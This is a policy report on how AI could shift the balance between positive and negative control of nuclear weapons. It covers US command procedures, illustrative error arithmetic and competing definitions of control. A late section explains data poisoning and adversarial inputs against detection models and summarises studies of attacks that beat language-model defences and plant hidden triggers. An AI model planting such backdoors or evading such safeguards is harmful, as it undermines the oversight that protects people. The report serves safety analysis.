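# How artificial intelligence changes the balance between positive and negative control of nuclear weapons

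## How nuclear forces are kept both ready and locked

Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons will fire when a legitimate authority orders it, and negative control is the assurance that they will not fire by accident or without such an order. Every state with a nuclear arsenal wants both, and relies on largely the same equipment and people to provide them. The sensors, networks, procedures and crews that link leaders to nuclear forces are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 American NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Department of Defense is replacing.

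Artificial intelligence (AI) is being considered for parts of the new architecture. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists faster decision support and better situational awareness among the possible gains, and automation risk among the concerns. Analysts disagree about whether AI adopted for speed and survivability would weaken negative control, leave it unchanged, or even strengthen it. To follow the disagreement, one needs to know roughly how the present safeguards work and why readiness and restraint conflict.

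### Always and never

John Steinbruner, a Brookings Institution scholar of command systems, wrote in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986) that preventing the unauthorized use of even a single weapon is the dominant objective in peacetime. Outside observers called this objective "negative control", a term the military did not normally use. If forces kept their peacetime procedures in a crisis, an enemy could defeat them by destroying the few people able to authorize their use, even if the weapons themselves survived. Steinbruner thought that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to incapacitate the other's command system. Military organizations had therefore set up a competing objective, positive control, and a crisis would shift the balance between the two. Formal alert procedures would govern part of that shift, but the rest would happen locally,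 in ways no central authority could fully direct or foresee.

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the tension the name most people now use. A paper on regional nuclear powers from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) credits him with the "always/never problem": states need their weapons always to be usable when they want them, and never otherwise. Feaver's own later treatment, written with Giles David Arceneaux, refers back to his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. (Other texts attach different meanings to "positive control".)

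Arceneaux and Feaver, in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, illustrate the dilemma with two policies. Leaders can authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which shortens the response to an attack but removes layers of authorization. Or they can impose heavy administrative oversight on every movement of the force, which guards against unwanted use but slows everything down and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike. Of their two classic types of command system, the assertive type leans towards "never" and the delegative type towards "always". They conclude that no nuclear state can avoid some trade-off between reliability and safety.

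The United States officially aims for more than a trade-off between positive and negative control. Hays describes "nuclear surety", the US term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, as a standard that leaves no margin for error on either side. People and equipment are fallible, so the system will still have some margin for error, and its designers have chosen where to put it.

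### From a warning to a weapon

Hays uses open sources to trace the American procedure through a hypothetical Russian first strike. Much of the detail is secret, so the account below is an outline.

Infrared satellites would probably give the first indication of a missile launch, and large ground radars, including stations in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, would then track the missiles. Their overlapping coverage serves "always", because the country could still detect an attack after losing one sensor. The requirement that at least two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, confirm a warning serves "never". False alarms are much of the reason this requirement is taken seriously. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack.

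Officers then discuss the evidence in a series of scripted conference calls. In the first, they assess the warning. In later calls, they bring in the president and prepare a response, and in the last they oversee the transmission of orders. The calls let several people challenge a mistaken reading, which makes a mistaken launch less likely, but they take time. An intercontinental missile may give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may give only a few.

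The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a case holding communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card called the "biscuit". He can give the order from the White House, from Air Force One or from an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as an airborne command centre. This mobility and the prepared plans both serve the "always" requirement.

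Sole authority supports both positive and negative control. The president needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, so none of them can hold up a response. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join a "decision conference", but only to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications. Reserving the decision to one person is also a way to keep it from rogue commanders, as Dumbacher, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out. It does not guard against misuse by the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper placing the decision with the president.

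If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn the order into an Emergency Action Message. They send this short encrypted text by every available route: satellite, several kinds of radio, and aircraft trailing very long wire antennas whose low-frequency signals can reach a submerged submarine. Most of the engineering at this stage serves "always". NC3 has to work during and after an attack on the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), so planners assume that some links will be gone. "Never" depends at this stage on message authentication. Crews hold sealed codes, valid for a limited time, and compare them with the message before they act on it. Authentication is one of the few measures that clearly serve both goals, because it also gives a crew grounds to act promptly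 on a real order.

Alert rates, the share of the force ready to go at short notice, serve "always". The two-person rule guards against unauthorised use by requiring two operators to each confirm the order and act, so that no one can carry out a critical nuclear task alone. Crews in the missile fields use a dual-key system based on the same idea. Split knowledge adds a further check, because no single person has all the information needed to arm or fire a weapon. As a backup, the E-6B aircraft that relay messages to submarines can send launch commands directly to the land-based missiles if the crews' launch centres are out of action. If the command centres on the ground are lost, a senior officer on board may direct nuclear operations, under procedures that remain classified.

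The last technical barrier is a coded lock on the weapon, called a permissive action link (PAL), which keeps it from being armed until someone supplies the right code. Most American nuclear weapons have one. A presidential memorandum on permissive links for weapons in NATO dates from June 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, and the crisis helped push the locks into service. No unclassified account of the current models exists. Hays reports the general belief that the highest levels of command hold the codes and send them out as part of the authenticated order. He also stresses that the designers wanted the locks to slow the process down.

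So the American system is redundant mainly in its sensors, command posts and communication links, and strict mainly about who may give an order and what a crew must have before it can fire. Some simple arithmetic shows why this arrangement makes sense.

### Two error probabilities

The wrongful-use risk, *u*, is the probability that a weapon fires without valid authority over a given period, such as a year. The failure-to-execute risk, *f*, is the probability that a valid order is not carried out. Adding them into one "total risk" would be a mistake, because a weapon is exposed to *u* every day of its service life, while *f* matters only if the order comes, which may never happen.

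Suppose a single component, such as an electronic switch or an officer with a key, stands between a weapon and its use. It opens wrongly with probability *a* = 0.01 and fails to open on a valid order with probability *b* = 0.02. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. With one such component, *u* = *a* and *f* = *b*.

If a second component is placed after the first, both must open, as in a simple version of the two-person rule. If their errors are independent, a wrongful firing needs two wrongful openings, so *u* = *a*², or 0.0001. A valid order now fails if either component sticks, so *f* = 1 − (1 − *b*)², or 0.0396. If the second component is instead placed alongside the first, as with a backup launch route, either is enough, so *u* = 1 − (1 − *a*)², or 0.0199, and *f* = *b*², or 0.0004.

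| Arrangement | *u* | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Two, both required | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |
| Two, either enough | 0.0199 | 0.0004 |
| Two, either enough, followed by a third that is always required | 0.0002 | 0.0204 |
| Three, any two required | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Two better components, both required | 0.000025 | 0.0199 |
| Two better components, either enough | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

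The second and third rows show the always/never dilemma. The fourth is closer to the American design, with redundant links feeding into a lock that no link can bypass. The extra path barely worsens *u*, because anything sent through it still has to pass the lock.

The lower rows show that reducing *u* does not have to increase *f*. Requiring any two out of three components lowers both compared with a single component, but needs more equipment. A better component also lowers both. If an improved version halves both error rates, to *a* = 0.005 and *b* = 0.01, using it alone halves *u* and *f*. Using two in sequence cuts *u* by a factor of 400 compared with the original single component and leaves *f* very slightly lower.

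But when the same two components are placed side by side, wrongful use stays almost exactly where it started, at 0.009975, and all of the improvement is in readiness. Whoever sets the requirements decides which way to use the component, since nothing in the component itself determines this.

This does not really refute Arceneaux and Feaver's claim that the dilemma forces trade-offs everywhere. At any given moment a state's components are fixed, and most changes of procedure will strengthen one kind of control and weaken the other. The claim is weaker as a statement about technology over time, as their own discussion of PALs suggests. With a lock, a unit can hold a weapon without being able to use it, so leaders can disperse weapons and keep central control further into a crisis. Dispersal therefore raises *u* less than it did. Decapitation is still a danger, because a locked weapon is useless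 if the people with the codes are dead.

The arithmetic assumes that the two components fail independently. Suppose instead that one wrongful opening in ten comes from a common-cause failure, a single fault that opens both components at once (a stolen code that works in both, or the same software error in each). Then *u* for two components in sequence is about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, roughly eleven times higher, and the second component adds far less protection than it would if failures were independent.

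The other is that *u* and *f* do not cover every disaster. If a president orders a strike because of a false alarm, the order is valid and the crews who obey it have made no error of either kind. Two-person rules and coded locks do not protect against this. Protection has to come earlier, from the sensors and the people who interpret them, which is also the part of the system where automation has been used longest.

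### What "AI" covers, and where it is in use

Artificial intelligence includes at least three kinds of software. In rule-based systems, programmers write the steps that turn inputs into outputs. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training data. The resulting rules may be hard for anyone to read, especially when the model is a neural network with many layers. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a form of machine learning trained on very large amounts of text, and they generate new text in response to requests.

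Rule-based automation has been part of nuclear warning almost from the beginning. Hays begins with SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptions. The early-warning radars that followed used automatic signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered returns, which was too difficult for operators to do unaided. By the 1970s, satellites in the Defense Support Program were using automated recognition to distinguish the heat of a missile plume from its background. Computers have therefore been part of nuclear command for about seventy years, and the open question is which computers to allow and at which steps.

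*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) gives one of the more specific public accounts of how the United States now uses AI in its nuclear forces. It summarizes an unclassified workshop with 30 participants from government, universities and think tanks, and is informed opinion rather than official disclosure. According to the paper, the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in these forces, for instance to fuse data for early warning, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. Whether it is considering generative AI, the family that includes language models, is unclear.

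Some of that exploration is publicly visible, mostly at the edges of the nuclear mission. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered conditions, and Hays describes work on using AI to separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Tuning such a filter involves a small version of the always/never problem, because a more sensitive setting raises more false alarms and a stricter one misses more real launches. A filter that discriminates better can reduce both errors. The Pentagon is also building AI-enabled networks to connect sensors and weapons in conventional war. Hays considers their tools directly relevant to NC3 but notes that the Air Force's part of the effort has not formally entered nuclear operations.

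There is less evidence of language models in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants in the 2025 workshop thought that training, simulation, war-gaming and some intelligence work adjacent to NC3 might be ready for language models, but added that nobody understood the risks well. They also noted that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Hays finds that the United States has still made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These statements can both be true, because software that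 prepares information for a commander can come into wide use before anyone has to decide whether it has entered a "decision point".

In the most recent outside assessment, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They did not think progress had stopped, and the nuclear use they named was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If they are right, one current application is meant to protect the command system from intruders, not to speed up launches.

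All of this concerns the United States and does not show what other nuclear powers have installed. According to the workshop summary, four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they have not agreed on what this requires in practice. China joined the United States in such a statement in November 2024. Even in the United States, the checks that would matter most are not public. NC3 systems undergo formal certification meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended, but the Pentagon classifies the directives that govern it. Outsiders cannot find out what standards a machine-learning component would have to meet, or whether one has already passed.

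## What "positive control" means in different texts

The Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying nuclear command systems secret, but it publishes its general standards for nuclear surety. Those standards use "positive" to describe measures that stop a weapon from going off, which is nearly the opposite of what the word has meant in "positive control" so far in this report. "Positive control" and closely related phrases have at least five meanings in writing on nuclear weapons and AI, so two people can agree that AI must not weaken positive control and still want to ban different systems.

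### Readiness and recall

Hays writes that positive control ensures that nuclear weapons "can always be used exactly as ordered". Other analysts use the term similarly. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* describes positive controls as the measures that keep weapons "always available for immediate use". In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2020) writes that the command system must assure "positive and negative control".

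The US military measures part of this kind of control. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Strategic Command's testing rules include the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and then do everything needed to commit a weapon. The analysis equates this probability with positive control. One minus this probability is the part of *f* that arises between the sending of an order and the crew's last action.

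Hays cites two Pentagon sources for his definition, the *Nuclear Matters Handbook* and an instruction on surety. The handbook's chapter *Nuclear Surety* gives the always/never rule in a footnote as insiders' slang, and does not attach "positive" to the "always" half. Its main text describes surety as a whole as keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". It also requires whoever has custody of a weapon to secure it so that positive control never lapses. A weapon in a well-guarded bunker would meet that requirement even if no launch order could reach it.

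Official usage is not consistent, though. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists NC3's functions from the same handbook, one of which includes "assuring positive control and preventing unauthorized use". Here positive control seems to be separate from preventing unauthorized use, as it is for Hays. The Mitchell Institute (2021) does not divide the idea when it writes that NC3 allows "positive control of these weapons in peace and, if necessary, in war".

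Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, used "positive control" for a procedure that Hays would class as negative control. Bombers that had taken off on an alert turned back unless they received a further order to attack. Burr (2010), presenting old Air Force films for the National Security Archive, treats "positive control" and "fail-safe" as two names for this procedure.

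The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* is an early description that uses only the second name. It promises "positive assurance" twice, once for each side of the dilemma. The first promise is that the bombers would not go on to their targets "unless specifically instructed to do so". The second is that part of the retaliatory force would already be in the air if the warning turned out to be real. In tests, the "go" word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft. In a real war the other 5 percent would have flown home, which is a failure of positive control in Hays's terms but the intended result in SAC's.

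"Positive" probably describes the order in SAC's use, where an attack cannot go ahead without a definite message, and the result in Hays's, where a weapon works on command. SAC's version also relied on crews to follow a rule, not on a physical barrier. Burr cites the memoir of a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who denied that any electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs and was amazed at how much depended on the crews' integrity.

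### Measures that prevent

The surety standards do ask for barriers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as Instruction 3150.02, presents four standards as "positive measures" to prevent the following:

1. A weapon produces a nuclear yield because of an accident or incident, or because a crew jettisoned it. This serves "never", against accidents.
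2. Someone deliberately pre-arms, arms, launches or releases a weapon without emergency war orders or the direction of competent authority. This serves "never", against deliberate misuse. The exception leaves room for a valid order but does not require that the order succeed.
3. Someone or something pre-arms, arms, launches or releases a weapon inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones such as a crash. This serves "never", against mistakes and malfunctions.
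4. Someone gains access or takes action without authority, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized arming or launch. This serves "never", against intruders and disloyal insiders.

All four standards are therefore about *u*, and none sets a target for *f*. The instruction addresses readiness elsewhere, in its definitions. Its definition of surety rules out any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", and it defines "use control" as positive measures that allow authorized use as well as prevent or delay unauthorized use. Positive measures can therefore serve both purposes, but the standards require them only for *u*.

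The instruction also uses "prevent" in a weaker sense than usual, meaning to minimize the possibility of an event without absolute assurance. The Department of Defense's handbook chapter sets numerical limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a credible accident, it must not exceed one in a million. These limits cover only part of *u*, because they exclude the case where a person obtains the right signals and sends them without authority.

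This wording dates back to at least 1996, when the Department of Defense's *DODD 3150.2* required "positive measures to prevent" such events. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon official, said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance between 1960 and the 2024 revision. The department presented that revision as a response to digital threats.

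The Energy Department, which designs and builds the weapons, is stricter about the number of measures. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires one positive measure to interrupt every credible path to an unintended detonation during the department's own work on the weapons, and a second, independent measure to do so if the first fails. This is the earlier arrangement of two components in sequence, but it explicitly requires them to be independent.

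### Human actions and human control

Congress used the word differently again in 2024. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) sets out a policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Positive" here most naturally means that a person has to act. A machine that launches unless a person stops it would not satisfy the principle, because it could launch without any human action.

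The handbook's surety chapter describes a hardware version of the same idea. American warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which block the firing system until they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses. One responds to a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter because the weapon cannot store it.

The words "in execution" mean that the required action comes after the president has decided. Software that shaped the decision by interpreting the warning or ranking the options would not violate this principle. General Cotton's promise to the Senate was broader, since it covered "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them.

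Advocates also describe the provision in broader terms than its text uses. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes it as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, claims that it keeps human judgment over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both descriptions shift the focus from carrying out an order to the judgment behind it.

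A fifth meaning comes from debates about AI and autonomous weapons, which use the terms "meaningful human control" and sometimes "positive human control". Here, control requires a person to understand what the machine is doing and be able to direct or stop it. An officer who follows an on-screen instruction to turn a key has taken a positive human action but may have no control in this sense.

### One sentence read five ways

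Suppose a law contains the sentence "AI must not weaken positive control", and its drafters forget to define the term. Officials then have to rule on five imaginary systems:

- A backup launcher fires the missiles when it concludes that the leaders are dead, although nobody has ordered it to.
- A crewless launcher fires as soon as it receives an authenticated presidential order, with no officers in between.
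- A filter blocks launch orders that look forged. It sometimes blocks a real one, and nobody can override it.
- A router gets more orders through a damaged network but gives intruders a new way to send false ones.
- An adviser recommends a response to the president, and its users cannot check its reasoning in the time available.

| System | Used as ordered (Hays) | No strike without a further order (SAC) | Measures that prevent wrongful use (surety standards) | Human action in execution (section 1638) | Active human hold on the machine |
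|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup launcher | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Crewless launcher | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Filter | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Router | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adviser | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

No two columns are the same, and no system gets the same answer from all five. The backup launcher passes under Hays's definition because it does nothing to hinder the orders that do arrive. Hays would still object to it, of course, but under the heading of negative control. The crewless launcher fails under the surety standards because the crew is itself a safeguard, and without it a single forged message is enough. (Another clause of section 1638 protects the validation of communications, so the router might fall foul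 of the act even though it leaves the human actions in place.)

Suppose that every order to the single component from the earlier arithmetic has to pass through the filter. If the filter catches nine wrongful orders in ten and blocks one genuine order in fifty, *u* falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and *f* rises from 0.02 to 0.0396. Someone who reads the law as Hays would must ban the filter even though it makes wrongful use ten times less likely, while someone who reads the law through the surety standards might want a filter on every missile.

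### Disagreements that survive translation

Some of this confusion disappears once people say which probability they mean. The law bans raising *f* under Hays's definition and raising *u* under the surety standards. SAC's rule sends a bomber with a broken radio home, so the fault adds to *f* and not to *u*. Section 1638 calls for at least one person in sequence with the machines, which will usually lower *u* and raise *f* a little.

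Hays and SAC then differ only in how they use the term. Both can accept that the recall rule reduced wrongful use and that some crews would have missed a real order. Likewise, an engineer who praises the router for strengthening positive control and a security officer who complains that the router weakens it may agree on every fact about the router.

They may also disagree about how much the router changes either number. A definition can't settle that, or how large an increase in *u* a state should accept for a given reduction in *f*. The second question depends on how likely a real order is, how much harm a failed response would do, and how bad one wrongful detonation would be. A design that lowers both numbers avoids this tradeoff, so people who expect AI to provide such designs disagree with people who do not about more than definitions.

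Neither *u* nor *f* fully measures human control over the decision itself. Both leave out some disasters, including a strike that the adviser recommends because of a false alarm, so proof that the locks still work does not answer someone who objects to the adviser for that reason.

The definitions of *u* and *f* also leave room for disagreement because both depend on what counts as valid authority. The Department of Defense's instruction counts a detonation "not authorized by the President" as unauthorized use. Suppose a president authorized the backup launcher in advance to fire if he were dead. On a literal reading, its launch would be authorized and the device would reduce *f*. Someone who believes a president cannot hand this authority to a machine would count the same launch as wrongful and add it to *u*. People with these two views could agree on the failure rate of every component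 and still disagree about whether the launcher had made the arsenal safer.

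## The view that AI bought for readiness will weaken safeguards

An automatic backup launcher is an extreme case. The more common fear is that *u* will rise gradually, without anyone deciding to raise it, as a state spends twenty years buying software to detect attacks sooner or to get orders through a damaged network.

Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

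1. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack will accept riskier automation.
2. The people who buy the automation can demonstrate the gain in speed, but not the loss in safety.
3. Each purchase changes little, so none of them prompts a review of the whole system.
4. When someone has to make the system faster, the safeguards that slow it down go first.
5. Wrongful use therefore becomes more likely.

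### Fear for the second strike

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that the more a country fears losing its second strike, the ability to retaliate with forces that survive a nuclear attack, the more attractive autonomous systems will look to it. Such a country may automate its warning system to react sooner, put nuclear weapons on crewless aircraft that can stay up longer than pilots can, or automate parts of the launch process. A country with a secure second strike gains little from these systems and still bears the risk of accidents.

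A simple decision rule shows why a government with a vulnerable arsenal would act on a less certain warning. Suppose that acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, failing to act on a real attack does harm *L*, and the warning is real with probability *p*. A government that minimizes expected harm acts when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). To use invented numbers, let *C* be 9. If the country's submarines would survive an attack, waiting does little harm, say *L* = 1, and the government should hold back until it is 90 percent sure. If the attack would destroy the whole arsenal, *L* might also be 9, and the threshold drops to 50 percent. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov put the odds that a satellite warning was real at 50/50, which is far below the first threshold and exactly at the second.

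Crewless aircraft and automated launch procedures affect *u* because they remove people who could have stopped an unauthorized launch. Launches on a false alarm do not count towards *u*.

Horowitz and colleagues offer China as an example. Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, which is partly why China is investing heavily in AI decision support, while American officials worry most about false alarms. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo that President Putin presented as an answer to American missile defences. By contrast, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21.

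These cases fit the hypothesis, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the insecure ones differ from the United States in many other ways. States may also have other motives to automate. A ruler who fears a coup may do it so that he has to trust fewer officers, as Horowitz and colleagues note. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add coercion as a motive: a state that invades a neighbour might automate its nuclear threat to make it believable. Even a state with a perfectly secure second strike could have this motive. They tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, and conclude that the risk should be taken seriously.

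Fear of a disarming attack can weaken safeguards even if it is unfounded. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will expose submarines, because an attacker would have to find, identify, follow and hit every boat at nearly the same time. But they warn that leaders who believed it could might still raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American use of AI for "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they take off. These operations give a rival a reason to automate, whether or not they would work.

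### Why the losses might go unnoticed

Testers can show in an afternoon's exercise that a new tool cuts the time to assess a warning from five minutes to two, but not that it has made a very rare failure slightly less rare. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. To demonstrate the one-in-a-million limit for a detonation in an accident, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Warning of a planned first strike is even harder to test, because Horowitz and colleagues note that no data exist on what precedes one. People may come to trust a tool that performs well for years in peacetime, even though that record doesn't show that it would be reliable in a crisis.

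The second premise is too strong as a general claim, though. Engineers establish a one-in-a-million limit by checking the design for independent barriers rather than waiting for accidents, and if someone removes a barrier, they can see from the drawing that it is missing. The premise is more convincing for components whose behaviour nobody can analyse in this way.

The third premise depends on small changes accumulating. If twenty successive changes each raise *u* by 10 percent, *u* ends up 6.7 times higher, although no reviewer saw a change larger than 10 percent. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to "creep its way into nuclear operations over time". They also expect risk-averse bureaucracies to adopt it slowly, and Scharre's more recent remark to War on the Rocks that nuclear AI is taking a back seat supports this. However, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research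 Institute wrote in February that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

These assessments may be about different equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems, such as surveillance sensors and intelligence networks. A review confined to nuclear equipment would miss changes in those systems.

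The fourth premise needs more amendment. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) separates safeguards that protect a commander's control from those that constrain the commander. Authentication of orders protects control, so commanders have good reason to pay for it. They tend to resist constraints such as a requirement for a second person's consent or a subordinate's right to refuse an illegal order. Torges is reasoning from incentives, mostly about future military AI in general, but if he is right, whether a safeguard slows a launch is a poor guide to whether it will be cut. Coded locks slow a launch but would probably survive, while the conference calls in which officers can challenge a warning seem more likely to be cut.

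### Less time to check

Suppose a missile gives 15 minutes' warning. Assessing the data takes 5 minutes and transmitting and executing an order takes 4, which leaves 6 for confirmation and decision. If a faster missile cuts the warning to 10 minutes, only 1 minute remains, and somebody will propose dropping a confirmation step. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist whose article in *Survival* is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, thinks new delivery systems could shrink the window to as little as 3 minutes. In this example, that would be too short even to transmit and execute an order.

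In the earlier arithmetic, dropping a check by requiring one component instead of two raised *u* a hundredfold and only about halved *f*.

AI can also relieve the pressure. If software assesses the data in 2 minutes, the 10-minute warning leaves 4 for confirmation and decision. The danger arises when planners use the saved minutes to justify demanding a faster launch. Horowitz and colleagues write that shorter procedures can give leaders longer to think, but that after an accident or misuse "there may be fewer steps and consequently fewer safeguards in place". They add that speed which gives one side more time may make both sides less safe if both acquire it.

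They also describe a case in which automation seems to have weakened a safeguard. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States took their missiles off their wartime targets, which ought to make an accidental launch less deadly. Software could reportedly restore the targets in ten seconds, which probably made the measure acceptable to leaders. But a Russian missile that launched without a flight plan would reportedly revert to its wartime target automatically. If so, the safeguard would fail in the kind of accident where it was most needed.

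### More places for a false message to enter

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, borrow the idea of a "trusted computing base" from computer security, where it means all the mechanisms in a system that enforce its security policy. For nuclear forces, the policy is the always/never rule, with detecting threats counted under "always". The trusted base therefore covers every critical system whose failure or compromise could break either half of the rule, including sensors and intelligence systems as well as locks.

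One standard way to protect such a base is to shrink its "attack surface", meaning all the points where an attacker can interact with it. Designers remove functions, restrict permissions, limit inputs or disconnect the system from networks. Avin and Amadae argue, however, that complex autonomous behaviour needs many functions and inputs. If each input independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised, the yearly chance that at least one is compromised is 1.0 percent with ten inputs and 4.9 percent with fifty.

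This does not mean that *u* rises fivefold, because a forged order still has to pass authentication and the lock on the weapon. A false report can succeed more easily, because the people who can issue a real order only have to believe it. Shanahan worries that errors could cascade from one AI system to another, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were seeing. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) found that players in a tabletop exercise trusted human sources more than machine advice. That preference would reduce the influence of some false reports, and of some true ones.

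Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorized launch. They also point out that attackers can use machine learning to find flaws in systems that don't use it, so refusing to adopt AI does not protect a state from such attacks. They recommend no autonomy and no machine learning in nuclear decision procedures, NC3 or nuclear surveillance, but would allow machine learning to monitor supply chains and personnel for signs of attack.

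### Models that nobody can fully inspect

A programmer can write a rule that raises an alert only if an infrared satellite and a radar both report a missile. An inspector can read the rule and test all four combinations of reports. A neural network that recognizes missile plumes has no comparable list of cases to test, only a large set of numerical weights. Avin and Amadae conclude that developers can specify and test the learning process but cannot examine the learned behaviour as thoroughly. Inspectors can also miss faults in conventional software. In 2007 a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line.

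Learned models are also vulnerable to two attacks that ordinary inspection may miss. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from. For example, an attacker could add doctored images to a plume detector's training set, in which a faint pattern always appears with the label "no launch". The detector may pass every normal test and then fail to detect a real missile that shows the pattern.

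An attacker creates an *adversarial input* by changing the data a model receives, not the model itself. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and reports a launch if the total is above zero. If the weights average 0.1 in size, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the total, adds 10 to the total. A person might see no difference in the image, but the detector could report a launch. The attacker needs a way to alter the signal, which is harder with a satellite's infrared sensor than with a photograph on a computer.

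In 2019 neither Horowitz and colleagues nor Avin and Amadae knew of a robust defence against adversarial inputs, though training a model on such inputs helped somewhat. Results for language models in 2025 were not much more encouraging. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. A plume detector trained on the military's own data would be harder to poison, and requiring a radar to confirm its reports would limit the damage, though one attack could defeat both if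 the radar's software learned from the same corrupted source.

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency writes that the greatest risk is the lack of a proper framework for evaluating models before deployment. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, but it is hard to know what evidence would satisfy that requirement for learned models.

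### What safety reviews take for granted

Nuclear fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that three assumptions behind past reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that governments can adequately test and validate the technology. AI also operates across systems rather than in one piece of hardware, and the people who build it generally do not understand nuclear operations.

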